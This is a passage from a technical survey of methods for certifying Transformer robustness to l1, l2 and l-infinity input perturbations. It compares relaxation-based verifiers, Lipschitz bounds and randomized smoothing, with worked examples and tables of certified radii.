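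Liu and colleagues call their version of this method BuFFeT. They start from the smaller of the two upper planes at each point, which is tighter than either plane but not linear. They write it as the first plane minus the ReLU of the difference between the planes, then replace the ReLU with a line of slope α through the origin. This gives the weighted average above and lets them choose α with two techniques from ReLU verification, a rule and an optimiser.

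The rule picks the second plane if the difference between the planes can rise further above zero than it can fall below, and the first plane if it can fall further. As printed, the rule always produces a tie, because the difference is zero at the centre of the rectangle and reaches plus and minus (q₊ − q₋)(k₊ − k₋) at two opposite corners. Liu and colleagues report that the rule certifies radii up to 1.8 times the baseline's at six layers, so their code presumably computes the maximum and minimum differently or breaks ties in a way that happens to help.

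The optimiser treats every α as a variable. It concretises the lower bound on the margin and uses the gradient of the result to adjust the αs until the bound is positive or time runs out. The planes still come from ranges alone, but the choice among them now depends on the norm. For l1 perturbations of one word, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient, so its gradient at each step usually comes from a single coordinate of the embedding, whereas for l2 it comes from all of them.

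Liu and colleagues tested BuFFeT only in l1 with one perturbed word. They used ten models, training Transformers with one, two, three and six layers and the four-layer TinyBERT separately on SST and Yelp. They ran 140 tasks per model, or 1,400 in total. At one layer, the optimised version matched CROWN-BaF or gained slightly. Its largest gains on a single task were 3.6 times at six layers and about 2.7 times on TinyBERT. The optimiser did worse than CROWN-BaF on one task, which can happen because the problem is not convex.

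The optimiser's starting point also matters. In one of their examples, it started from random αs and took about 600 steps to find a tighter bound on the margin than the baseline's. Starting at α = 0 would have matched the baseline's bound from the outset.

### Curved bounds and the 85 per cent figure

Huang and colleagues tested the same family of blended planes in all three norms, along with a second family that they derive from curved bounds. To compare the two, rescale q and k to variables u and v that run from −1 to 1, leave out the linear terms that all the bounds share, and measure height in units of the product of the two half-widths. The lower bounds on uv are then:

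- original planes: −(u + v) − 1 and (u + v) − 1
- blended planes: a(u + v) − 1, with a between −1 and 1
- convex quadratic: (u + v)²/2 − 1

The quadratic's mean gap is 2/3, compared with 1 for any of the planes. But a verifier that propagates linear functions cannot use the quadratic directly, so Huang and colleagues use its tangent planes, which are valid lower bounds because the quadratic is convex. They choose the point of tangency by optimisation.

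This second family is never tighter than the first on a single product with fixed ranges. The tangent plane with slope a is a(u + v) − 1 − a²/2, which lies a²/2 below the blended plane with the same slope. Tangents with slopes beyond ±1 lie on or below one of the original planes throughout the rectangle. This fits the experiments, where the blended planes have the larger average radius in all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and norm. On the one-layer SST model, the tangent planes do worse than even the original planes, with an average l1 radius of 2.62 compared with 2.86.

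The blended planes improve the average radius by 0.3 to 10 per cent on models with one to three layers. These gains can't be compared directly with BuFFeT's figure of 3.6 times, which comes from the best task on a six-layer model. In both papers, the advantage tends to grow with depth, as one would expect if tighter products narrow the ranges in every later layer.

Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that their method verifies 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods cannot, but in their results that it performs better than the baseline in more than 85 per cent of cases. Their counts support the second statement. One of the two new methods has the largest radius in 849 of 990 cases, or 86 per cent (89 per cent in l1, 86 per cent in l2 and 82 per cent in l-infinity). One count must be a misprint, because it gives 54 wins among 50 cases, but correcting it would barely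 change the total.

### Bounding softmax as one function

GaLileo, the method of Zhang and colleagues, replaces CROWN-BaF's chain of exponentials, reciprocal and product with a single pair of planes for each attention weight. A weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score, so its minimum over a box of scores is at the corner where its own score is lowest and all the others are highest, and its maximum is at the opposite corner. GaLileo's lower plane passes through the minimum and its upper plane through the maximum. It computes the slope for each score separately, varying that score while holding the others at their corner values, which keeps the computation manageable as sentences get longer.

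In the earlier example of two tokens with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, this gives the weight's exact range instead of allowing a weight of 1.36. At the center of the box, where the true weight is 0.5, GaLileo's planes give bounds of about 0.47 and 0.53.

However, the published slope formula is not sound for every box. Suppose the first score lies between 0 and 1 and the second between −1 and 0. When both scores are 0, the first token's weight is 0.5. Raising the first score to 1 or lowering the second to −1, with the other held at 0, increases the weight to 0.731, so the formula makes the lower plane rise by 0.231 in each direction. When both scores change, the plane reaches 0.962, which is above the true weight of 0.881, so it is not a lower bound. The more cautious slopes in the paper's general theorem also fail here, because their plane reaches 0.893.

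The error is in the proof, which assumes that one score's effect is never smaller when the other scores have moved away from the corner. Softmax violates this because it flattens as a weight approaches 1. The upper plane fails in the mirror-image case. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) reports that GaLileo's original code is not public, so it is hard to tell whether the experiments used the printed formula. If they did, some of the reported gains may come from bounds that are too tight to be valid, and the radii do not prove robustness.

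GaLileo takes only score ranges as input, so its planes must be valid bounds over the whole box those ranges define, even if an l1 or l2 perturbation cannot reach most of it. CROWN-BaF's planes have the same limitation.

### The best possible bound from score ranges

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found the exact optimum over such a box. They consider one row of attention, the weights that one position gives to all K tokens, and assume that the later layers have assigned a fixed coefficient cⱼ to each weight. The verifier must then minimize the sum of cⱼ times weight j over all scores within their ranges.

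This sum is a weighted average of the coefficients. Raising a score pulls the average towards that token's coefficient, so the average is smallest when tokens with small coefficients have their highest allowed scores and the rest have their lowest. The algorithm sorts the coefficients and tries each possible cut-off, so it checks K + 1 candidates instead of all 2ᴷ corners. With coefficients 0, 1 and 2 and every score between 0 and 1, the four candidates are 1, 0.636, 0.733 and 1, so the exact minimum is 0.636.

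No sound method that uses only the coefficients and the score ranges can give a lower bound above 0.636, because the sum equals 0.636 at a score vector within those ranges. A tighter bound requires more information, such as which scores can be high at the same time.

This limit matters for l1 and l2 because the shape of the ball creates this kind of correlation between scores. Suppose two scores equal x₁ and x₂, both are zero before perturbation, and ε is 0.5. Each score ranges from −0.5 to 0.5 under all three norms, so the box is the same.

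| Smallest weight on the first token | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum over the score box | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| True minimum on the ball | 0.378 | 0.330 | 0.269 |

The box is exact only for l-infinity perturbations. In l1, lowering the first score by 0.5 uses the whole perturbation budget, so the second score cannot also rise. A verifier could recover the true minimum by bounding the difference x₁ − x₂ as a single linear function before computing a numerical bound. The dual norm of its coefficients, (1, −1), is smallest for l1 perturbations and largest for l-infinity. DeepT computes softmax from such differences, which preserves the dependence between scores.

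When only one word is perturbed, the box loses no precision in most rows of the first attention layer, because only the perturbed word's score varies in those rows. In the perturbed word's own row, all the scores vary together because they share its query. From the second layer on, correlations between scores can matter in every row.

Vertex-CROWN, the verifier that Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built around the algorithm, also loses information by replacing the value-side coefficients with numerical lower bounds, minimising each row separately and adding up the results. The bound therefore allows an l1 or l2 perturbation to use its full ε in every row. This loosens the bound less for l-infinity, where each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the others, although rows that depend on the same coordinates may still need contradictory changes to them.

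All the image tests use l-infinity, so they measure the gain from exact softmax bounds in the norm that suits them best. On small one-block Transformers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with 16 image patches and ε = 0.03, Vertex-CROWN certified 77.8 per cent of correctly classified images and CROWN certified 20.3 per cent. On a fuller block with a feed-forward layer, trained on pictures of clothing, a hybrid that takes the better of the two bounds raised the certified share from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent at ε = 0.02. A smaller gain is expected here because exact softmax bounds do not tighten the bounds on the feed-forward layer.

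### Keeping the correlations between scores

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond score ranges by using polynomial Zonotopes, whose terms may include products of noise symbols. In the first layer of a model that doesn't normalise its input before attention, these represent every score exactly as a quadratic function of the perturbation. The method subtracts one score from another in this quadratic form, so that shared terms cancel, and only then computes numerical bounds on the difference. If the difference cannot change sign, the same token always receives the most attention.

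On a small model, this method certified the most-attended token in the first layer more often than CROWN did, by 7.5 to more than 40 percentage points. The certificates concern the attention pattern rather than the predicted class, and the tests perturb all tokens within an l-infinity ball. The guarantees for deeper layers are weaker because they rest partly on an error term estimated by sampling and multiplied by a safety factor.

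The first-layer bound would be easy to adapt to other norms. For a difference c + a·δ + δᵀHδ, where δ has norm at most ε, the dual norm bounds the linear part by ε‖a‖q. In l1, the quadratic part is at most ε² times the largest absolute entry of H. In l2, it is at most ε² times the largest eigenvalue of H, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. Neither bound needs a box around the scores.

### Tightening the ranges or splitting them

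A verifier can also keep the same attention formulas but give them narrower ranges. *DROWN* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) does this by carrying two pairs of linear bounds through the network. One pair uses zero as the lower line for every ReLU whose range crosses zero, and the other uses the line y = x. At each later nonlinear step, the verifier concretises both pairs and keeps the larger lower limit and the smaller upper limit. The result is sound because both ranges contain every possible value. Each concretisation uses the dual norm, so the method works directly with l1 and l2 balls.

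DROWN improves certified radii much more than GaLileo does. The two papers appear to test the same three-layer models, since they report identical CROWN-BaF radii for them. On SST, GaLileo raises the average l1 radius by 4 per cent and DROWN by 82 per cent. On Yelp, the increases are 32 per cent and 360 per cent. In these models, the ReLU relaxation seems to have loosened the bounds more than the softmax relaxation did. Tightening the relaxation of the feed-forward layers may therefore increase certified radii more than tightening that of attention.

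Branch and bound splits a range in two and verifies each part separately. The prediction is certified only if both parts succeed, and the verifier can keep splitting any part that fails. Splitting q's range in the middle halves the largest gap between the product qk and its planes. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extended the technique from ReLU to products, division and other functions in a verifier called GenBaB. GenBaB looks up good splitting points in a table computed in advance and estimates which split would improve the bound most.

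The GenBaB experiments include Vision Transformers but focus on l-infinity balls, so they don't show how well branch and bound works for Transformers under l1 or l2 perturbations. The mechanism would still apply to these norms. On the branch where q ≤ p, the verifier can add β(q − p) to the margin for any β ≥ 0. This term is never positive on that branch, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on the margin. If q has coefficients a on the input, the verifier takes the dual norm of w + βa instead of w and chooses β to get the best bound.

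Splitting could even recover some of the ball's shape. When q and k are linear in the input, some corners of their rectangle may be unreachable by any perturbation in the l1 or l2 ball. Once the splits isolate such a corner, raising the multipliers can push its lower bound as high as needed, and the verifier can discard it. But the number of splits can grow exponentially. In Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's tests on small attention blocks, a branch-and-bound verifier averaged 268 to 395 seconds per trial and left at least half of the trials uncertified.

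### Whether the gains depend on the norm

Three of these methods have published radii for Transformers in all three norms. The table gives the average radius divided by the baseline's.

| Comparison | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended planes / original planes, Yelp, 1 layer | 1.10 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Blended planes / original planes, Yelp, 3 layers | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| DROWN / CROWN-BaF, SST, 3 layers | 1.82 | 1.73 | 1.70 |
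| DROWN / CROWN-BaF, Yelp, 3 layers | 4.60 | 4.66 | 4.67 |
| GaLileo / CROWN-BaF, SST, 6 layers, width 128 | 1.32 | 1.34 | 1.38 |
| GaLileo / CROWN-BaF, Yelp, 6 layers, width 256 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.24 |
| GaLileo / CROWN-BaF, Yelp, 6 layers, width 512 | 2.91 | 1.89 | 1.59 |
| GaLileo with Zonotopes / DeepT, Yelp, 3 layers | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.10 |
| GaLileo with Zonotopes / DeepT, Yelp, 6 layers | 1.02 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
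| GaLileo with Zonotopes / DeepT, Yelp, 12 layers | 2.33 | 2.72 | 3.11 |

For most models, the gain is almost the same in every norm. In GaLileo's comparison with CROWN-BaF, the three ratios differ by at most 0.09 for 19 of 20 models. This makes sense because both verifiers in each comparison use the same dual norm, and neither adapts its attention formulas to the shape of the ball. Changing the norm therefore scales both radii by a similar factor, which cancels in the ratio.

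The exception is the six-layer Yelp model of width 512, where GaLileo's advantage is greatest in l1. The radii for this model look unusual for both verifiers. Its l1 radius is 3.1 times its l2 radius with CROWN-BaF and 4.8 times with GaLileo, while on the other three six-layer Yelp models the ratio is 3.9 to 4.3 with either verifier. Each average covers the words of only ten sentences, so a few words with large radii could produce this pattern, which makes it weak evidence for a special advantage in l1.

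The Zonotope results show the opposite pattern at twelve layers, where the gain is greatest in l-infinity. At six layers, DeepT itself is better in l2 and l-infinity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the mixed results to Zonotopes needing parallel upper and lower bounds, so a softmax relaxation that works well with separate slopes may lose its advantage. With one model at each depth, these rows do not establish a trend across norms either.

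The same tables help answer the open question of how much DeepT improves on CROWN-BaF. On the Yelp models of width 128, DeepT's radii are about 1.4 times CROWN-BaF's in every norm at three layers. At six layers they are about 11 times as large in l1, 16 times in l2 and 19 times in l-infinity. This supports the view that DeepT's advantage appears mainly in deeper models. However, the DROWN paper reports an average l1 radius of 0.427 for DeepT on the three-layer Yelp model, while the GaLileo paper reports 0.795. If the lower figure is right, DeepT does worse than CROWN-BaF in l1 on that model. The two papers share a first author and agree on CROWN-BaF's radii, so the discrepancy probably comes from how they ran DeepT.

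### Cost and combinations

| Method | Norms tested on Transformers | Cost compared with its baseline | How it uses the shape of the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| BuFFeT, optimised | l1 | 33 to 97 times the time | Chooses planes using the dual norm |
| Blended planes of Huang and colleagues | l1, l2, l-infinity | About 5 times the time at three layers | Chooses planes using the dual norm |
| GaLileo | l1, l2, l-infinity | About the same time | Softmax planes use score ranges only |
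| Vertex-CROWN hybrid | l-infinity | About 11 times the time on a full block | Attention bound uses ranges only |
| DROWN | l1, l2, l-infinity | About 1.5 times the time, 7 to 9 times the memory | Takes the dual norm of two sets of coefficients |
| GenBaB | l-infinity | Depends on the number of splits | Can exclude unreachable corners |

The sorting step in Vertex-CROWN takes almost no time. Nearly all the extra time goes into computing the score ranges, the value coefficients and the bounds on the layers after attention. BuFFeT is slow because it repeats the whole propagation at each optimisation step. On six-layer SST models, it took an average of 974 seconds to find one radius, compared with 11 seconds for CROWN-BaF.

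Several of these methods can be combined because they tighten different steps. Liu and colleagues used BuFFeT with the 2023 convex softmax bounds on a three-layer SST model at a fixed radius. BuFFeT alone raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46 per cent, the softmax bounds alone by 1.18 per cent, and the combination by 1.61 per cent. The gains are nearly additive but small at this depth. A verifier can also run two sound methods separately and keep the better bound on each margin, as the Vertex-CROWN hybrid does. This can never reduce the certified radius, and a method that retains the l1 or l2 structure can compensate for one that uses ranges alone.

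## Certifying with Lipschitz constants or random noise instead

The verifiers described so far bound the output of each Transformer operation separately, and the errors add up. A Lipschitz certificate instead bounds how steeply the margin can fall near the input. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote, which creates a new classifier that cannot change too steeply. Both methods rely on the dual norm because the dual norm of a gradient gives the fastest possible change per unit of perturbation.

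### Dividing the margin by its steepest slope

When the input moves in a straight line from x₀ to x₀ + δ, the margin changes at the rate ∇m·δ, where ∇m is the margin's gradient at the current point. By the formula for linear functions, this rate is at most ‖∇m‖q‖δ‖ₚ. Let L be the largest dual norm of the gradient anywhere in the ball of radius R around x₀. Then the margin cannot fall below m(x₀) − L‖δ‖ₚ inside that ball, which gives:

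certified radius = m(x₀)/L, or R if R is smaller

L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin. If it holds on the whole input space, the limit R is no longer needed, and a single ordinary run of the model gives both the prediction and its certificate.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives a certified radius based on the whole vector of class scores. If the lp norm of the change in that vector is at most L times the lp norm of the perturbation, the radius is the margin divided by (2^(1/q) · L). The factor 2^(1/q) is the dual norm, lq, of (1, −1), the coefficients that subtract the rival's score from the winner's. It equals 1 for l1, √2 for l2 and 2 for l-infinity perturbations.

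### Operator norms, layer by layer

The simplest way to find a Lipschitz constant for a network is to multiply the constants of its layers. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is an operator norm, the largest possible norm of Wδ when δ has norm at most 1. The input and output norms can differ. The table gives examples for the matrix with rows (3, −4) and (1, 2).

| Input norm | Output norm | Calculation | Value |
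|---|---|---|---|
| l1 | l1 | Largest l1 norm of a column | 6 |
| l1 | l2 | Largest l2 norm of a column | 4.47 |
| l2 | l2 | Largest singular value, or spectral norm | 5.12 |
| l-infinity | l-infinity | Largest l1 norm of a row | 7 |
| l-infinity | l2 | Search over all sign patterns | 7.07 |

The operator norm of W is easy to compute when inputs are measured in l1, because the worst perturbation is at a corner of the l1 ball, where only one coordinate changes and the output is a single column of W. It is also easy when outputs are measured in l-infinity, because the computation can take the dual norm of each row separately. For l2 to l2, the norm is the largest singular value, and repeatedly multiplying a vector by W and its transpose gives estimates that converge to it.

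The operator norm from l-infinity to l2 is hard to compute exactly. The worst perturbation is again at a corner of a cube, but in 256 dimensions the cube has 2²⁵⁶ corners. A fast exact method would also solve max-cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. √d times the spectral norm is always an upper bound, which here is 7.24 instead of 7.07.

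Suppose a network applies ReLU to Wx and computes the margin by subtracting the second output from the first. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 in all three norms, and the subtraction's constant is the dual norm of (1, −1).

| Perturbation | Product of the layers' constants | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 6 |
| l2 | 5.12 × √2 = 7.24 | 6.32 |
| l-infinity | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 |

The exact constants come from the steepest gradient, (2, −6), where both ReLUs are active. The product is larger in l2 and l-infinity because it is exact only when the worst perturbation for the first layer also produces the worst input for the second.

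This looseness grows with depth. If one layer multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1 and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10, the network returns its input unchanged, but the product of the l2 constants is 100. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 145 million parameters while limiting every weight matrix. With a bound below 10, the model reached 21.2 per cent accuracy on internet text. To match an ordinary model's 39.4 per cent, it needed a bound of 10²⁶⁴. A margin of 10 would then give a certified radius of about 10⁻²⁶³. The model's activations stayed small on real text, with a largest entry of 160 in one batch, so the product is probably a poor measure of its actual sensitivity.

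Designers of certifiable image classifiers avoid much of this loss by using orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve l2 length, so every layer has Lipschitz constant 1. This works best in l2, because a column of a 256-by-256 orthogonal matrix has l2 norm 1 but can have an l1 norm as high as 16. For an l1 perturbation, it is therefore better to measure the hidden values in l2, and the certified radius is then the same as for an l2 perturbation.

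### Why dot-product attention has no global constant

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant in any lp norm if its inputs are unbounded. The proof uses a token whose vector is zero. All its attention scores are zero, so it gives every token the same weight, and its output is the average of their values. If the token moves slightly away from zero, the weights shift towards some tokens and away from others, at a rate that grows with the variance of the other tokens. This variance has no upper limit.

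Suppose there are three one-dimensional tokens, 0, s and −s, and each is its own query, key and value. The first output is 0, and its derivative with respect to the first token is 1/3 + 2s²/3, which is 1 for s = 1, 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100. With s = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.1 changes its scores for the other two to 10 and −10, and its output rises from 0 to almost 100.

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant because it multiplies queries by keys. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) shows that softmax alone has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every lp norm, so *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (2023) is misleading when it attributes attention's failure to be Lipschitz to the softmax calculation.

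### Changing attention or bounding it locally

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key, and compute both with the same matrix. A token far from the query receives an exponentially small weight, so distant tokens can no longer make the output change arbitrarily fast. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the resulting bound depends on the sequence length but not on the size of the inputs.

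The bound grows with the number of tokens n, roughly as log n in l-infinity and as √n log n in l2. Going from 32 to 512 tokens about doubles the l-infinity bound and multiplies the l2 bound by about eight. Kim and colleagues also cite a separate l1 bound that grows no faster than log n.

LipsFormer computes attention scores with a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which leaves out the division, much as Shi and colleagues did. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) instead builds layers from gradient flows, which move a point downhill on a function. If the function is convex and the step is small enough, a step never increases the distance between two points.

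That guarantee holds only for l2 distance. Subtracting the mean is a downhill step of this kind, and its constant is 1 in l2 but 2(d − 1)/d in l1 and l-infinity, where d is the number of entries. This is almost 2 when d is large. A design with constant 1 in l2 can therefore have a bound that almost doubles at every layer in the other norms, unless the bound is computed in l2 and then converted.

The alternative is to keep dot-product attention and bound its slope only on the inputs that matter. Attention is smooth, so it has a finite constant on any bounded region, including a perturbation ball. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derive an l2 bound that takes the attention weights into account. Part of their bound is a factor for each row of weights:

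p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights in the row

It is 0.5 when two tokens share all the attention equally. It falls to about 0.03 when the largest weight is 0.98 and the second largest is 0.01, and to 0.01 when 100 tokens have equal weights. Earlier bounds used only the norms of the inputs and weight matrices, so they could not distinguish these cases.

However, a certificate needs the largest slope on the whole ball, and a bound at x₀ covers only that point. In the three-token example with s = 100, if the first token is at 0.5 instead of 0, almost all its attention goes to one token and the slope is nearly zero. At 0, only 0.5 away, the slope is 6,667. Computing the largest slope on the ball requires ranges for the attention weights, much as relaxation does. Yudin and colleagues use their bound as a training penalty, which improved resistance to attacks but does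 not prove robustness.

### Certified l2 accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a model's prediction is both correct and certified at a given radius. Papers on Lipschitz certification often use an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14 on a colour scale from 0 to 1. *LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) and *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) report results at this radius for models derived from or inspired by Transformers. The table also includes *CertViT* (2023), which uses the distance-based attention of Kim and colleagues. Each cell gives ordinary and then certified accuracy, in per cent, for models trained without extra synthetic images.

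| Model | How positions exchange information | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CertViT* | Distance-based attention | 75.1 / 33.1 | 46.2 / 9.1 | 36.3 / 2.3 |
| LipShiFT, 49 million parameters | Shifts | 71.8 / 63.2 | 43.3 / 34.1 | 36.2 / 28.1 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | Shifts | 85.0 / 73.2 | 57.4 / 44.1 | 45.5 / 35.0 |

The two newer models do much better, but neither contains attention. Instead, they move some features of each image patch to neighbouring patches, which preserves l2 length. The only model in the table with attention loses more than half its accuracy on CIFAR-10, and almost all of it on Tiny ImageNet, when only certified predictions count. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues still knew of no Transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

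The LipShiFT figures also need checking. Menon and colleagues scale down their Lipschitz constant to account for dropout, which randomly switches off hidden values during training. This is sound only if the finished network scales its values by the same factor. Common software instead rescales the values during training and leaves them unchanged afterwards. If LipShiFT does the same, the reported radii would be too large.

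On ImageNet, a LipNeXt model with two billion parameters classifies 57.0 per cent of images correctly and certifies 41.2 per cent at an l2 radius of 36/255. A second model, which Hu and colleagues trained for an l2 radius of 1, classifies 41.0 per cent correctly and certifies 22.4 per cent. These certificates are deterministic and also hold in l1 at the same radius, but they are much weaker in l-infinity. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 colour values, an l2 radius of 36/255 guarantees an l-infinity radius of only about 0.65/255, less than one step of an 8-bit colour scale.

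For language, *WARP* (2026) corrects a Transformer's mistakes by changing an inner layer, then derives an l2 radius from the margin and a Lipschitz bound. This radius applies to a hidden representation rather than the input embeddings, so certifying robustness to a changed word would also require a bound on how far the earlier layers can move that representation.

### Smoothing a classifier with Gaussian noise

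Randomized smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's structure. It runs a base classifier on many copies of the input, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every coordinate. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent answer. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, give the standard l2 radius, which Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019:

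radius = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most and second most likely classes under noise. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5, p₁ is 0.9 and p₂ is 0.05, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2023) points out that experiments commonly use the simpler formula σΦ⁻¹(p₁), which treats all other classes as a single class. With the same values, this formula gives 0.64.

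The simpler formula is also a Lipschitz certificate. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class at x, and let h(x) = σΦ⁻¹(p(x)). A lemma in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states that h has an l2 Lipschitz constant of 1 whatever the base classifier, so noise provides the known constant that attention lacks. Since h is positive exactly when p exceeds one half, it works like a margin, and dividing it by the Lipschitz constant of 1 gives the radius.

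As with any l2 certificate, the same radius holds for l1. For l-infinity, the radius shrinks by a factor of √d, because the dual norm is l1, and the l1 norm of the gradient of h can be √d times its l2 norm. An l2 radius of 0.64 becomes an l-infinity radius of about 3/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.4/255 for an ImageNet image with 150,528 colour values.

For a single word with a 256-dimensional embedding, the factor is only 16, and only that word's embedding needs noise. If t words can change, each within its own l1 or l2 ball, the certified radius per word is the smoothing radius divided by √t.

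### Better l1 radii

A different noise distribution can take advantage of the l1 ball's shape. With uniform noise between −λ and λ on every coordinate, the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ. Moving one coordinate by r shifts the cube, and at most a share r/(2λ) of it covers new points. No entry of the gradient of p can therefore exceed 1/(2λ), which is a direct bound on the dual norm for l1:

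l1 radius with uniform noise = 2λ(p − 1/2)

The density of Laplace noise falls exponentially with l1 distance. If the noise has scale b, an l1 change of size r can multiply the probability of a wrong answer, 1 − p, by at most e^(r/b). That probability stays below one half if r is less than b ln(1/(2(1 − p))). The table compares the l1 radii when each kind of noise has a standard deviation of 0.5.

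| Probability of the predicted class | Gaussian | Uniform | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 1.38 |

No noise distribution gives the largest certified radius at every class probability, so the choice depends on how well the base classifier performs under each kind of noise. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes uniform noise as the state of the art for l1 and Gaussian noise as the best for l2, where uniform noise did poorly. For l-infinity, it cites proofs that the certified radius shrinks with dimension under any noise if the certificate uses only the class probabilities.

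Estimating the gradient of p as well as p itself improves Gaussian certificates. If only p is known, the certificate must allow for a gradient that points along a single coordinate, where an l1 change does as much harm as an l2 change of the same size. If the gradient's largest entry is small, this case cannot occur and the l1 radius grows. With this method, the l1 radius depends on the l-infinity and l2 norms of the gradient, and the l-infinity radius depends on its l1 and l2 norms.

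Estimating the full gradient for a CIFAR-10 image would take about 10 billion samples. Estimating only the gradient's l2 and l-infinity norms takes far fewer, so Mohapatra and colleagues could use 200,000. Their method clearly improved the l1 radii but barely changed the l2 radii, which were already close to optimal. The method is impractical for l-infinity perturbations because they require the gradient's l1 norm, which still takes a number of samples proportional to the dimension.

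### Use on vision Transformers

An ordinary pretrained classifier performs badly on very noisy images. The usual solution is to remove the noise first with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to reverse the addition of noise. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser becomes part of the base classifier. However, the denoiser does not always restore the original image. Hedayatnia and colleagues show that errors in the estimated noise give the classifier images unlike its training data, and they retrain the classifier on the most damaging cases.

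*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies smoothing to BEiT-large, a vision Transformer with 88.6 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The method guides the denoiser towards the original image in several steps, each using a noisy view of that image. Together, views with noise levels σ₁, σ₂ and so on count as one view with level σ, where 1/σ² is the sum of the 1/σᵢ². The usual l2 formula still applies if that sum stays within a fixed limit.

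| Share of images certified correct at radius 0 | σ = 1.0 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step denoising | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| Guided denoising with five votes | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

The test used 250 images, so the difference is only four images at σ = 1.0 and 21 at σ = 1.5. Radius 0 means the prediction was correct and statistically certain, with no minimum robustness required, so these figures cannot be compared with LipNeXt's 22.4 per cent at radius 1. To certify an image at that radius, the smoothed model at σ = 1.0 would need a class probability of at least 0.84.

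### What the noise costs

Nobody can compute the class probabilities of a large network under random noise exactly, so the certificate uses a lower confidence limit from a finite sample. This caps the radius even if the network assigns every noisy copy to the same class. With σ = 0.5 and a 0.1 per cent chance of error, 1,000 matching predictions certify an l2 radius of at most 1.23, and 100,000 raise that maximum only to 1.91. The runs are independent, so they can be spread over many processors, but each certificate still needs all of them.

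The smoothing guarantee also applies only to the smoothed classifier. The underlying Transformer may still change its answer after a tiny perturbation, so anyone relying on the certificate has to deploy the majority vote, which takes more computation and is less accurate. A relaxation certificate covers the trained Transformer itself and has no risk of sampling error. But researchers have demonstrated relaxation under l1 and l2 perturbations mainly on small text classifiers of up to twelve layers, while smoothing already works on a large pretrained vision model.

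## Measuring certified radii and comparing them across norms

Whether l1 and l2 robustness is harder to certify than l-infinity robustness depends on the measure. In published tests on small text Transformers, certified radii are largest in l1 and smallest in l-infinity, and verifiers take about the same time in all three norms. It is less clear which norm's certified radii are closest to the true ones, because the available upper bounds suit some norms better than others.

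### The size of the radii

Shi and colleagues randomly picked ten correctly classified test sentences of at most 32 tokens. They perturbed one word at a time, at every position, and averaged the certified radii. Their upper bound on each true radius is the distance to the closest word that flips the label. Each cell of the table shows the average certified radius from CROWN-BaF, the average upper bound and, in brackets, the first as a share of the second.

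| Model | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 1.809 / 13.917 (13%) | 0.483 / 1.005 (48%) | 0.043 / 0.155 (27%) |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.512 / 15.452 (3%) | 0.149 / 1.103 (14%) | 0.013 / 0.161 (8%) |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.284 / 15.041 (2%) | 0.072 / 1.090 (7%) | 0.006 / 0.187 (3%) |
| SST, 1 layer | 2.689 / 8.849 (30%) | 0.454 / 0.658 (69%) | 0.036 / 0.111 (32%) |
| SST, 2 layers | 1.969 / 8.367 (24%) | 0.315 / 0.628 (50%) | 0.024 / 0.105 (23%) |
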